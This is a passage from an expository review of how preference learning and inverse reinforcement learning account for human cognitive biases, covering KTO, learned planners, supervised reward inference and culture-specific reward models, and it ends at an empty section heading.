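Developers of language models face a similar inverse problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer infers a reward function from their choices and trains the language model to score well on it. The usual method assumes these choices follow a Boltzmann model. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the same assumption but trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

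Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced this choice model with one based on prospect theory. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and it needs only a verdict of good or bad on each response. For a prompt x and a response y, let

r = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before. A positive r means that training has made the response more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own responses, which KTO estimates roughly to save time. The value of a response is then

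v = λ₁ σ(g(r − z₀)) if people called it good, and v = λ₂ σ(g(z₀ − r)) if they called it bad

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training increases v. The constant g sets how quickly the curve flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues write it as β, but it is not Boltzmann's β. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ replace the loss-aversion coefficient.

This formula keeps less of prospect theory than the name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the exponent of 0.88 with the logistic curve because the exponent made training unstable. They left out probability weighting because, they argued, people never see the full range of responses a model might give. Their defaults set g to 0.1 and both weights to 1, which removes loss aversion. They chose these defaults, which apply to every annotator, by testing which settings produced the best-performing language models, not by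 measuring people. Only the general shape of the curve comes from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 25 graduate students.

The method worked well. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and with one 7-billion-parameter model it outperformed DPO even after the researchers had discarded 90% of the good examples. Tests on another model compared different versions of the value function, using school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

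| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, bad responses count double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, good responses count double | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| KTO, straight line instead of S-curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The S-curve clearly matters, but human loss aversion does not seem to help. Counting bad responses double lowered both scores, even though a weight of two is close to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 and to the 1.96 that *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives from a recent meta-analysis. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that weighting bad responses more heavily may still suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

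These results are weak evidence that annotators think as prospect theory describes. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO may instead succeed because the curve is flat at both ends, so training largely ignores examples that look badly mislabelled. They also consider it almost certain that people judge text differently from monetary gambles, and ask how the right value function varies between individuals.

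Later work extended the idea. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same value function to models that refine a whole text in steps, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the approach to continuous control. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, restore probability weighting. They assume that people overrate the chance of extreme responses from a model, as they do with extreme payouts from a gamble. Their method limits how much training can change the probability of each word or word fragment, keeping the ratio of new to old probability between 0.22 and 4.48. It also updates the reference model regularly, so the standard of comparison changes as the model improves.

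With these changes, models trained on a fixed set of old responses followed instructions as well as models trained on fresh ones. Without them, training on fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the limits on probability added the rest. Liu and colleagues use the same limits for all annotators and chose them because they gave the best results. They did not measure anyone's perception of probability, which they consider intractable for so many possible outputs.

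### Adjusting the rationality parameter

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives each comparison its own β. One of its examples is a classic puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A second language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects such a bias. The method then sets

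β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and s controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of two datasets, the researchers used s = 30 and t = 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05 and hardly counts. The judge assesses the choice and not just the question, so a statistician who answers the Linda puzzle correctly keeps full weight. In a test on the smaller dataset, a version that looked only at whether the question invited bias did no better than ordinary training.

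The larger dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training with the adjusted β, the model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. The improvement over ordinary training depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but was almost zero for the four on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance.

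The same list of biases and the same constants s and t apply to every annotator. The researchers chose the constants by testing how well different values separated biased from unbiased answers on held-out questions, again without measuring human annotators. They acknowledge that the best values may differ between annotator populations, and that letting a language model decide which of people's stated preferences to discount risks paternalism.

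This method uses less psychology than Evans and colleagues do. They can count a visit to the doughnut shop as evidence that someone prefers the café, because their model describes how temptation changes behaviour. A low β only makes the system ignore a choice. That is safer if the details of the bias are uncertain, but it loses the extra information that Chan and colleagues found in biased behaviour.

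### Keeping the form and fitting the strength

Critics can fairly object that the constants of prospect theory come from a small number of students, and that the people who rate language models are not representative either. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the latter problem in their own training data. Supporters of a shared model can reply that the objection applies to the constants but not to the theory's form, so they can still use a shared form with fitted parameters.

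The original experiment gives this reply some support. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their parameters to each student separately. Prospect theory predicts that people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this whole pattern, though the strength of their attitudes varied. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

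Fitting a strength need not take much data either. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from 20 responses per simulated person, five for each of four known goals. They also ran a study in which seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls. The observer inferred people's goals more accurately with a β fitted to their behaviour on other goals than with the default of β = 1.

Individual estimates can be noisy. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles in two separate sessions, their answers from the two sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average. This is a reason to estimate bias strengths for whole groups, or to adjust individual estimates toward group averages.

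The reply also depends on the model having the right form of bias. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β helped with short-sighted people but not with optimists. At some strengths of optimism, no value of β could reproduce their behaviour. If another population's bias differs in kind, not just in strength, fitting the strength of a familiar bias will not correct the inference.

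## The case for learning the bias model from data

If nobody knows what form a bias takes, an observer can try to learn it from examples. Shah and colleagues grant that a complete list of human biases would be better than learning them, but no such list exists, and people may depart from their aims in ways that psychologists have not described. They tested whether a neural network could learn how someone plans, including their biases, and use that to infer what the person wanted. Later researchers have used their test as a benchmark.

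### Assumptions in place of a list of biases

Since any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, Shah and colleagues could not avoid assumptions altogether. They looked for ones that did not name a particular bias:

- Assumption 1: a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
- Assumption 2a: the person is close to optimal.
- Assumption 2b: the observer knows the person's reward function for some tasks.

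Assuming that a person plans in the same way in every task (Assumption 1) lets the observer combine evidence from many tasks, but it does not exclude the sign-flipped account, in which the person's planning is just as consistent. The observer can exclude that account by assuming that people are nearly optimal (2a) or by checking how the person behaves in tasks with known rewards (2b).

In an interview with Filan (2020), lead author Rohin Shah could not give Assumption 1 a formal definition. A planner that follows a different rule in every environment is still one planner, so the assumption has to mean something like "one reasonably simple planner". The code implements this with a single neural network for all the tasks, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules. Shah and colleagues call the assumption very strong. People probably use special shortcuts for particular tasks, so a planner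 learned from how someone drives may mispredict how they save. People in another population may also plan differently.

### Training a network to plan like a person

Value iteration is the standard way to solve the Bellman equation. It starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. On a grid, each round spreads the value of a reward one square further. A value iteration network imitates these rounds with the layers of a neural network, but uses adjustable weights in place of the true transition probabilities. If a person overestimates the chance that their moves will succeed, the network can learn the probabilities the person seems to be using.

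Write w for the environment, r for the reward function and θ for the weights. The network f then plays the part of the planner:

policy = f_θ(w, r)

The training error is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log f_θ(a|s), summed over states and actions. It is small when the network assigns high probability to the person's actions. Gradient descent lowers the error in many small steps and can adjust the weights, the reward function or both.

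With known rewards for some tasks (Assumptions 1 and 2b), the method has two steps:

1. Take the tasks with known rewards, hold those rewards fixed, and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.
2. Freeze the weights. For each remaining task, adjust a guess at the reward function until the network's output matches what the person did there.

Without known rewards (Assumptions 1 and 2a), it has four:

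1. Generate random environments and reward functions, and compute the optimal behaviour for each.
2. Train the network to imitate that behaviour.
3. Freeze the network and use it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour more closely.

The last step lets the network move away from optimal planning to fit the person's mistakes. How far it moves depends on the number and size of the training steps, so nobody sets the strength of Assumption 2a directly. Filan suggested adding a penalty for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed this would be easier to control and said the team had used the first approach they thought of because it seemed to work.

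### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people, called demonstrators. Each task was a random map of 14 by 14 squares with walls and seven rewarded or penalised squares. The demonstrator could stay still or move in four directions, but sometimes slipped sideways when moving. The observer saw the demonstrator's complete policy for each map.

Six demonstrators chose without noise: an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent, an overconfident agent that overestimated the chance of a move succeeding, and an underconfident agent that underestimated it. The other six were the same but with Boltzmann noise added. Each demonstrator supplied policies for 8,000 maps. The method with known rewards trained the planner on 7,000 of these policies and their rewards, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The method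 without known rewards received only the 8,000 policies, and for its first two steps it simulated 7,000 more from an optimal agent.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then used it to infer rewards without learning anything more about the demonstrator. They also tried an exact planner, a smoothed form of value iteration with no learned weights. They scored each method by computing the best behaviour for the inferred reward and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that behaviour earned.

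| Observer's planner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, optimal choice assumed | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, Boltzmann choice assumed | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned without known rewards, weights and rewards adjusted together | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, learned without known rewards, weights and rewards adjusted in turn | 84.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
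| Exact value iteration | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Shah and colleagues say their method without known rewards adjusts weights and rewards together, an approach that averages 86.4%. But their full results list the 86.2% they quote for it on the optimal demonstrator under the variant that adjusts them in turn, which averages 85.0%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, mostly because they didn't require guessing whether a demonstrator was noisy. The network that assumed optimal choice did as well as the one with known rewards when demonstrators had no noise, but did very poorly on some of the noisy ones. The network that assumed Boltzmann choice was instead weak on demonstrators without noise.

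Known rewards helped less than Shah had expected. Their whole advantage came from two of the twelve demonstrators, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. On these two, the method with known rewards scored 98.5% and 98.8%, while the method without them scored 75.8% and 77.0%. On the other ten, the method without known rewards averaged slightly higher, at 88.4% to 87.7%. The results on the two noisy discounters are also the clearest sign that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it, since assuming Boltzmann choice gave only 77.3% and 74.5% on them.

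### Did the network cost more than it gained?

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic. They concluded that the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning, and that agents would need a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases. As evidence, they cited the results for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network with known rewards scored 86.9%. Part of the loss may come from the network's size. It had ten rounds of value iteration, which Shah thought too few to express optimal planning exactly on these maps.

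Their full results are more mixed. The exact planner beat the network with known rewards on all six demonstrators without noise, although its model was wrong for five of them. On the six noisy demonstrators it lost five times, sometimes by a wide margin. For the demonstrator whose only fault was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner scored 8.7% and the network 91.4%. Over all twelve, the network with known rewards was 17.6 points ahead. An exact planner that expected the right amount of noise might have done well on both groups, and Shah told Filan that anyone content to assume Boltzmann choice would do better without the network. So the loss far outweighs the benefit when the observer already has a roughly correct exact model, but learning can be far better when that model leaves out something important, such as the noise here.

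Correcting for most of the biases in the experiment also could not have raised the score much. Without noise, the exact planner, which ignored the demonstrators' biases, earned over 96% of the possible reward for four of the five biased demonstrators and 87.5% for the myopic one. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator who takes an overcautious route to that square still reveals where it is. The results are therefore weak evidence about biases that lead people to the wrong outcome, such as those behind the naive person's missed film or the smoker's daily cigarette.

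The experiments are also limited because the demonstrators always knew the map. Filan objected that people do not have a perfect model of the world, and that many of their biases are mistaken beliefs about it. Shah replied that a planner can take in the true model, distort it and plan with the result. In these experiments, though, the rules of movement were the same on every map, so the network could learn one distorted version of them without learning how a person would misjudge an unfamiliar environment.

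### Accurate predictions from a worthless reward

Shah and colleagues also ran the method without known rewards and without its near-optimal start, so that the network began with random weights and learned the planner and the rewards together. Assumption 1 was then the only one left. They measured how often each planner and inferred reward function, used together, predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the results were:

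| Observer's planner | Actions predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value iteration | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned together with rewards, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned together with rewards, random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The randomly initialized network predicted the demonstrators' actions best but inferred a useless reward function. That reward function earned 2.6% of the possible reward on average across the twelve demonstrators, and −3.9% when training alternated between the weights and the rewards. Because positive and negative rewards on the maps roughly balanced, a random reward function would earn about zero. The exact planner predicted actions little better than a random guess among five, partly because several actions are often equally good, but it recovered the reward almost perfectly.

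The impossibility theorem explains this result. Adjusting both the planner and the rewards freely gave the network more ways to fit the behaviour, which improved its predictions but left the reward arbitrary. Starting from a near-optimal planner instead of a random one solved the problem in these experiments, with the same data and the same network.

The result matters for work on real people, where predictive accuracy is often the only test. Kim and colleagues fitted their model of varying planning depth to people who played two simulation games. The model combines several planners that look ahead by different distances, and a second network chooses how much to rely on each one in each situation. Besides the 52 people who crossed a road, they studied 47 who overtook cars on a motorway, and the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 62.9% to 71.8%. Measures based on the inferred planning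 depth correlated with players' own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which is some independent evidence that the depth reflects something real about them. The reward function had no comparable check. Better predictions cannot establish that the reward is meaningful, although the model's restrictions on the planner may well keep it so.

### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

An observer who has known rewards can learn to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner and working backwards through it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2026) train a network to do this in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They treat behaviour as a sign of what someone wants, even when it is not an attempt to get it. For example, a person who points at a cup makes the goal clear without getting any closer to picking it up.

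The training data consist of many tasks. Each task comes with some recorded behaviour, τ₁ to τ_N, and a set of states s with known rewards R(s). One network, f, condenses the recordings into a summary of the task, and another, g, uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

( g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s) )²

The labelled states need not appear in the recordings. Choosing them separately is often better, because they can then cover all the states a machine might later visit.

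Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this method becomes Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other use of the same behaviour would yield more reward on average. The proof has three parts. First, the network converges to the prediction with the smallest average squared error, which is the expected reward given the behaviour. Suppose that people in the training data who made a certain gesture wanted the cup 70% of the time and the plate 30% of the time, and that fetching the right object gives a reward of 1. The network then learns to predict 0.7 for the cup and 0.3 for the plate. Second, because total reward is a sum, a machine that maximises these expected rewards also maximises its expected total, so it fetches the cup. Third, small prediction errors cause only small losses. If every predicted reward is within δ of the expected one, the machine's total falls short of the best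 by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights, that the network can represent the right answer, and that the labelled states cover the whole environment. Real training guarantees none of these. A Bayes-optimal machine can also be wrong about an individual, since it still brings the cup to the 30% who wanted the plate.

#### Results on the maps and on a robot arm

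Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark of Shah and colleagues with the same number of known-reward tasks, 7,000, using 5,000 to train and 2,000 to decide when to stop. Their network took the demonstrator's policy as input, in the form of an image, and produced a reward for every square. It came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators, and for each one it did at least as well as the older method with known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because it did not have to build a planner and then invert it.

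Shah and colleagues found in 2019 that learning with a neural planner was inaccurate. The new result suggests that the planner was the weak part, at least when the observer has thousands of examples with known rewards. The result doesn't apply to an observer without such examples, because the direct method has no counterpart to Assumption 2a.

The other tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the standard set-up, the network trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. Schwarzer and colleagues then trained the arm on the inferred rewards and measured how close it came to the goal, on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means being at the goal throughout. In one test the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a destination, but the recordings showed only a gesture towards that destination. The arm scored 0.82 when trained on the inferred rewards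 and 0.90 when trained on the true rewards. Three standard methods that imitate or assume good behaviour scored zero or less.

In a harder test, the simulated demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal, on the wrong side of the table. For the simpler task of reaching a point, the method still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 with the true rewards. An observer who made Assumption 2a would have gone to the wrong place. The method handled consistent mistakes like this better than very noisy behaviour, because a consistent mistake still identifies the goal once the network has learned the pattern. Chan and colleagues also found that a known bias can be informative, although here the network learned the bias from examples.

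Such results take a lot of labelled data, especially for the harder task:

| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True rewards | 0.96 | 0.90 |

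These scores are for the demonstrator that circled the mirrored goal. Most failures occurred when the labelled states left out places that the arm later explored. The network sometimes mistakenly gave those places high rewards, and the arm learned to go to them. A variant that predicted the goal's position instead of the rewards did much better with little data, scoring 0.93 and 0.76 after 80 tasks. It works only if the researcher already knows that a position fully describes the person's goal. This is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm, but it hardly ever holds for what people want in their lives.

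The method also depends on the behaviour in training and in use coming from the same distribution. The network does not form an explicit model of how people plan, so it cannot detect that a new person plans differently. If it is trained on demonstrators who circle the mirror image of their goal and is then given one who circles the goal itself, it will send the arm to the wrong side. Schwarzer and colleagues state openly that the kind of behaviour can be unknown but has to stay the same.

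### Estimating a bias when the goal is known

The methods so far use known rewards as a step towards inferring unknown ones. A related line of work stops at the first step and asks what behaviour reveals about a bias when the observer knows the goal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* studies drivers who cannot attend to everything on the road. It assumes that a driver forms a simplified picture of the scene, containing only some of the objects, and then plans perfectly for that picture. The probability of forming a picture C is

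P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C) )

V(C) is the reward the driver would really get by acting on the picture, and |C| is the number of objects in it, which stands for mental effort. In the last term, which is the bias, nᵢ(C) counts the objects of type i in the picture, and λᵢ is the driver's tendency to notice that type. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a positive λ for ice, and someone from southern California a negative one. In one simulated scene, a driver with a λ of −10 for ice crosses a patch where slipping is fairly harmless but avoids another near parked cars. With a λ of −100, the driver crosses both.

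To estimate the λs, the observer considers every picture the driver might have formed, works out how likely the observed route would be under each, and adds up the results:

P(route | λ) = Σ P(route | C) P(C | λ)

The estimate is the set of λs that makes the observed routes most likely. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and gave the observer 125 routes from each. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well but often misjudged the one about parked cars, because a bias is hard to infer from behaviour when people override it at high stakes. The penalty was 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, so nearly every driver paid attention to parked cars where they mattered, whatever their bias.

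The same researchers tested whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver without modelling attention. They let it fit the amount of random error, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. The fitted driver was more erratic than the real one and sometimes missed the goal. It also kept to one of two icy patches that the real driver had crossed about equally often. This shows that a few plausible extra rewards cannot reproduce the effects of the bias. A more flexible reward function still could. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, a reward that can differ for every action in every state could match how often the driver took each action, though it would be a bizarre account of what the driver wanted.

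A larger test used ten scenes of recorded traffic from the driverless-car company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three biases for each of 215 simulated drivers, which suggests that individual estimates could be practical. But the drivers were again programs that followed the assumed model exactly, and each attended to only one other vehicle. The researchers call testing on human drivers an important next step.

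The researchers chose in advance which objects or movements could attract attention, so the model has the same form for every driver and only its parameters are fitted. A bias they had not listed would distort the estimates. They suggest learning the form as well when data are plentiful. For now, like the models in the previous section, the method needs little data. It uses minutes of behaviour from each driver, whereas the learned planner needed thousands of maps.

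### Where known rewards could come from

All these methods, except the version that assumes near-optimal behaviour, need tasks for which the observer already knows what people want. Shah told Filan that this was unrealistic. In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function. With people, the closest a researcher can come is to give them a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they measured people's rationality, or to have them play for points. The observer must then assume that the players want only the points. If some of them drive slowly because they enjoy the scenery, a learned planner will treat their enjoyment as a bias and correct for it in every other task.

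Filan proposed paying people in lottery tickets. Money is a poor measure of what people want, since a second thousand dollars usually matters less than the first. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so by the standard theory of rational choice they are worth exactly twice as much as one. The experimenter would then know the reward function without knowing how much the person values the prize. This too involves a normative assumption. In prospect theory, people give small chances extra weight, and an experimenter who uses the tickets this way assumes that the extra weight is a mistake rather than a taste for long shots.

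Schwarzer and colleagues hope to replace known rewards with estimates based on occasional ratings, choices between options or facial expressions, which would be much easier to collect. But ratings and choices are also behaviour, so turning them into rewards requires a model of how people rate and choose. If raters share a bias, the network will learn to treat it as part of what they want.

Even with good labels, the people whose preferences the observer infers must resemble the people in the training data. Known rewards are easiest to obtain in games and simple physical tasks, where everyone agrees on the goal, but people may plan differently there than they do for their savings or their health. For someone who smokes every day and says they want to stop, the observer would need training examples from similar smokers, labelled with what those smokers really wanted, which is what the method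 was supposed to infer.

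## The case for a separate model for each population

Developers can make the training examples resemble the people a machine will serve by collecting them from the same population. Supporters of population-specific models argue that if people in different places choose differently, a model fitted to one group produces wrong inferences about the others, and a model fitted to the average may produce wrong inferences about everyone.

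Suppose that people in Easton count a later reward at 0.9 of its value and people in Weston count it at 0.6, and that an observer uses the average, 0.75, for both towns. Ann, in Easton, signs up for a course that takes 10 units of effort now and is worth 12 to her later, because 0.9 × 12 is 10.8. Will, in Weston, turns the course down although it is worth 15 to him, because 0.6 × 15 is only 9. With a factor of 0.75, a person should sign up only if the course is worth more than 13.3 to them, so the observer wrongly concludes that Ann values the course more than Will does.

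An average over a population can also fail to describe anyone in it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) cites work on raters who judge a language model's answers, where one rater likes short answers and another likes long ones. An observer who assumed that all the ratings came from one person would infer that this person likes both short and long answers but dislikes anything in between.

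### Splitting $100 in four countries

*Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters* (Nouri, Georgila and Traum, 2014) studies the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split $100 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer very little. In practice, proposers offer much more, responders often refuse low offers, and both habits vary between countries.

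Nouri and colleagues considered three explanations for this variation. People in some countries might be better at getting what they want, they might expect different behaviour from their opponents, or they might have different goals. They found the first hard to believe for such a simple game and set out to test the third. In their model, a player values each possible outcome as a weighted sum:

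value = w₁ × own gain + w₂ × other's gain + w₃ × (own gain / other's gain) + w₄ × smaller of the two gains

Nouri and colleagues first set the weights by hand, using the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They marked each score as high or low and gave each mark a set of weights chosen from 1, 2 and 4. For example, they took "masculinity" to mean competitiveness, so a high score gave a weight of 4 to one's own gain and 1 to the other's gain. They then multiplied the weights across dimensions.

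Simulated players with these weights made average offers within about $6 of real ones in seven of nine countries. The error was $12 in Japan and $20 in Israel, where people offered $41.71 on average and the simulated players offered $21.66. The average error over all nine countries was $5.0, compared with $4.2 for predicting the nine-country average of $37 for every country. The hand-set cultural weights were therefore less accurate than ignoring culture, although the $37 average could be calculated only from the real offers.

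Nouri and colleagues then learned the weights by IRL for the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia. They had no records of whole games, only the distributions of offers and refusals that a 1991 experiment reported for its first and last rounds. From these they built simulated proposers and responders for each country and had them play five-round games. The IRL algorithm worked as follows:

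1. Start with a random policy and let it play against the country's simulated opponents.
2. Compare its play with that of the country's own players, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.
3. Learn a new policy that maximises the new reward function.
4. Repeat until the two kinds of play are close enough.

The researchers measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For both roles in all four countries, the learned rewards came closer to the human data than random rewards or a reward for money alone. For American proposers, the divergence was 2.84 with the learned reward and 19.82 with the reward for money.

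To test whether the rewards were specific to each country, they took each country's reward function and trained a new policy with it against the opponents of every other country:

| Behaviour to match | US reward | Japanese reward | Israeli reward | Yugoslav reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposers | 2.84 | 7.32 | 14.13 | 11.78 |
| Japanese proposers | 7.71 | 1.58 | 4.89 | 14.25 |
| Israeli proposers | 3.92 | 5.93 | 1.27 | 19.52 |
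| Yugoslav proposers | 3.32 | 7.90 | 19.84 | 1.73 |
| US responders | 0.08 | 6.77 | 0.08 | 19.10 |
| Japanese responders | 14.94 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 15.25 |
| Israeli responders | 7.62 | 6.95 | 0.10 | 13.08 |
| Yugoslav responders | 7.51 | 8.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Each country's own reward fits its proposers best by a wide margin. The Israeli reward fits responders in all four countries almost equally well, so one reward function would have been enough for them.

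Nouri and colleagues also ran a simpler test, with a less favourable result. They compared each learned policy directly with the human data from every country, without retraining it. The policy learned for Japanese proposers matched American proposers better than the American policy did (a divergence of 1.05 against 2.84), and it matched Israeli proposers better than the Israeli policy did. Its divergence averages 1.20 across all four countries, compared with 1.65 for the countries' own policies. The American responder policy matched responders in every country at least as well as that country's own policy did.

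The two tests may disagree because a reward function learned in one environment need not carry over to another. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in a single environment leaves the reward partly undetermined, so a reward learned against Japanese responders could fail against American ones even if proposers in both countries wanted the same things. Nouri and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of the work, *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the algorithm may not have fully converged or may have needed more features. The learned rewards are evidence that players care about more than money, but only weak evidence that their goals differ between countries.

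### Keeping promises in three countries

Haim, Gal and colleagues directly compared separate models with a pooled one in *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*. Their participants were 90 students from the Beirut area, 119 from the Boston area and 32 from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. (These numbers add up to 241, but they give the total as 222.) Each student played a board game against a computer agent, which they believed was a person. Players crossed coloured squares by giving up chips of the same colour, and many needed chips that only their opponent had. They could agree on a trade and then send fewer chips than they had promised, or none.

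Haim and colleagues used standard machine-learning classifiers to predict whether players would accept an offer, how far they would keep an agreement, and whether the player and the computer agent would each reach their goals. They trained a separate model for each country and a pooled model on the Lebanese and American data, without Israel. In the table, the column for both separate models shows their average accuracy, weighted by the number of cases from each country.

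| Prediction | Lebanon alone | US alone | Both separate models | One pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player accepts an offer | 75.0% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 65.9% |
| How far player keeps an agreement | 97.5% | 85.7% | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Player reaches goal | 93.9% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Computer agent reaches goal | 87.2% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Haim and colleagues conclude that separate models do as well as pooled ones or better. On the same mix of cases, the separate models were only half a percentage point more accurate at predicting whether players would reach their goal. They also cite a larger gap, 93.9% accuracy for the Lebanese model and 85.3% for the pooled model, but Lebanese players were easier to predict because 95% of them reached the goal.

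Separate models have a clear advantage in predicting acceptance, where they gained eight points. Much of that gain may come from the difference in overall acceptance rates. Players accepted 39% of offers in Lebanon and 75% in the United States, and the pooled model was not given each player's country. Always guessing refusal in Lebanon and acceptance in the United States would be right about 70% of the time. A shared model with one extra number for each country might therefore have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

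### Sharing onions in an online kitchen

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, argue that no single moral code suits every culture, and that a machine should learn local values by watching people, as a child does. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as white and 110 as Latino, to play a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. A second, computer-controlled cook had to walk much further for onions and kept calling for help. The player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups.

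In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered on average, and white players shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant, but players within each group varied far more, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation between players. Women made up 78% of the white players and 52% of the Latino players, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning also influenced sharing.

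In the second round, players moved to the harder kitchen, and the other cook helped half of them. The players who got help shared significantly more when they returned to the easier kitchen in round three, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between Latino and white players was no longer significant in round three. How another cook acts for one minute can therefore affect the behaviour from which a machine is supposed to learn a culture's values.

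Oliveira and colleagues trained a reward function for each group on data from the first round. The data were 2,958 short recordings of a player carrying an onion, 476 of which ended at the bridge. They used maximum-entropy IRL, which applies Boltzmann rationality to whole routes. A small neural network turned 18 numbers describing the kitchen into a reward. The algorithm repeatedly calculated how often a player with that reward would visit each situation, compared this with the recordings and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

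An onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the white one, relative to 1 for an onion in the player's own pot. The Latino reward function also favoured sharing more strongly in six new kitchen layouts. The researchers then used both numbers in a different problem, where an agent with a regular income decides whether to give money to a poorer one. They replaced "onion" with "resource" by hand, and the agent with the Latino values donated more often. They did not ask people to play the donation game, so the result shows that the learned numbers can guide a new decision but not that people would decide the same way. They note that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it as a local gift-giving tradition.

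### Different rewards or different biases?

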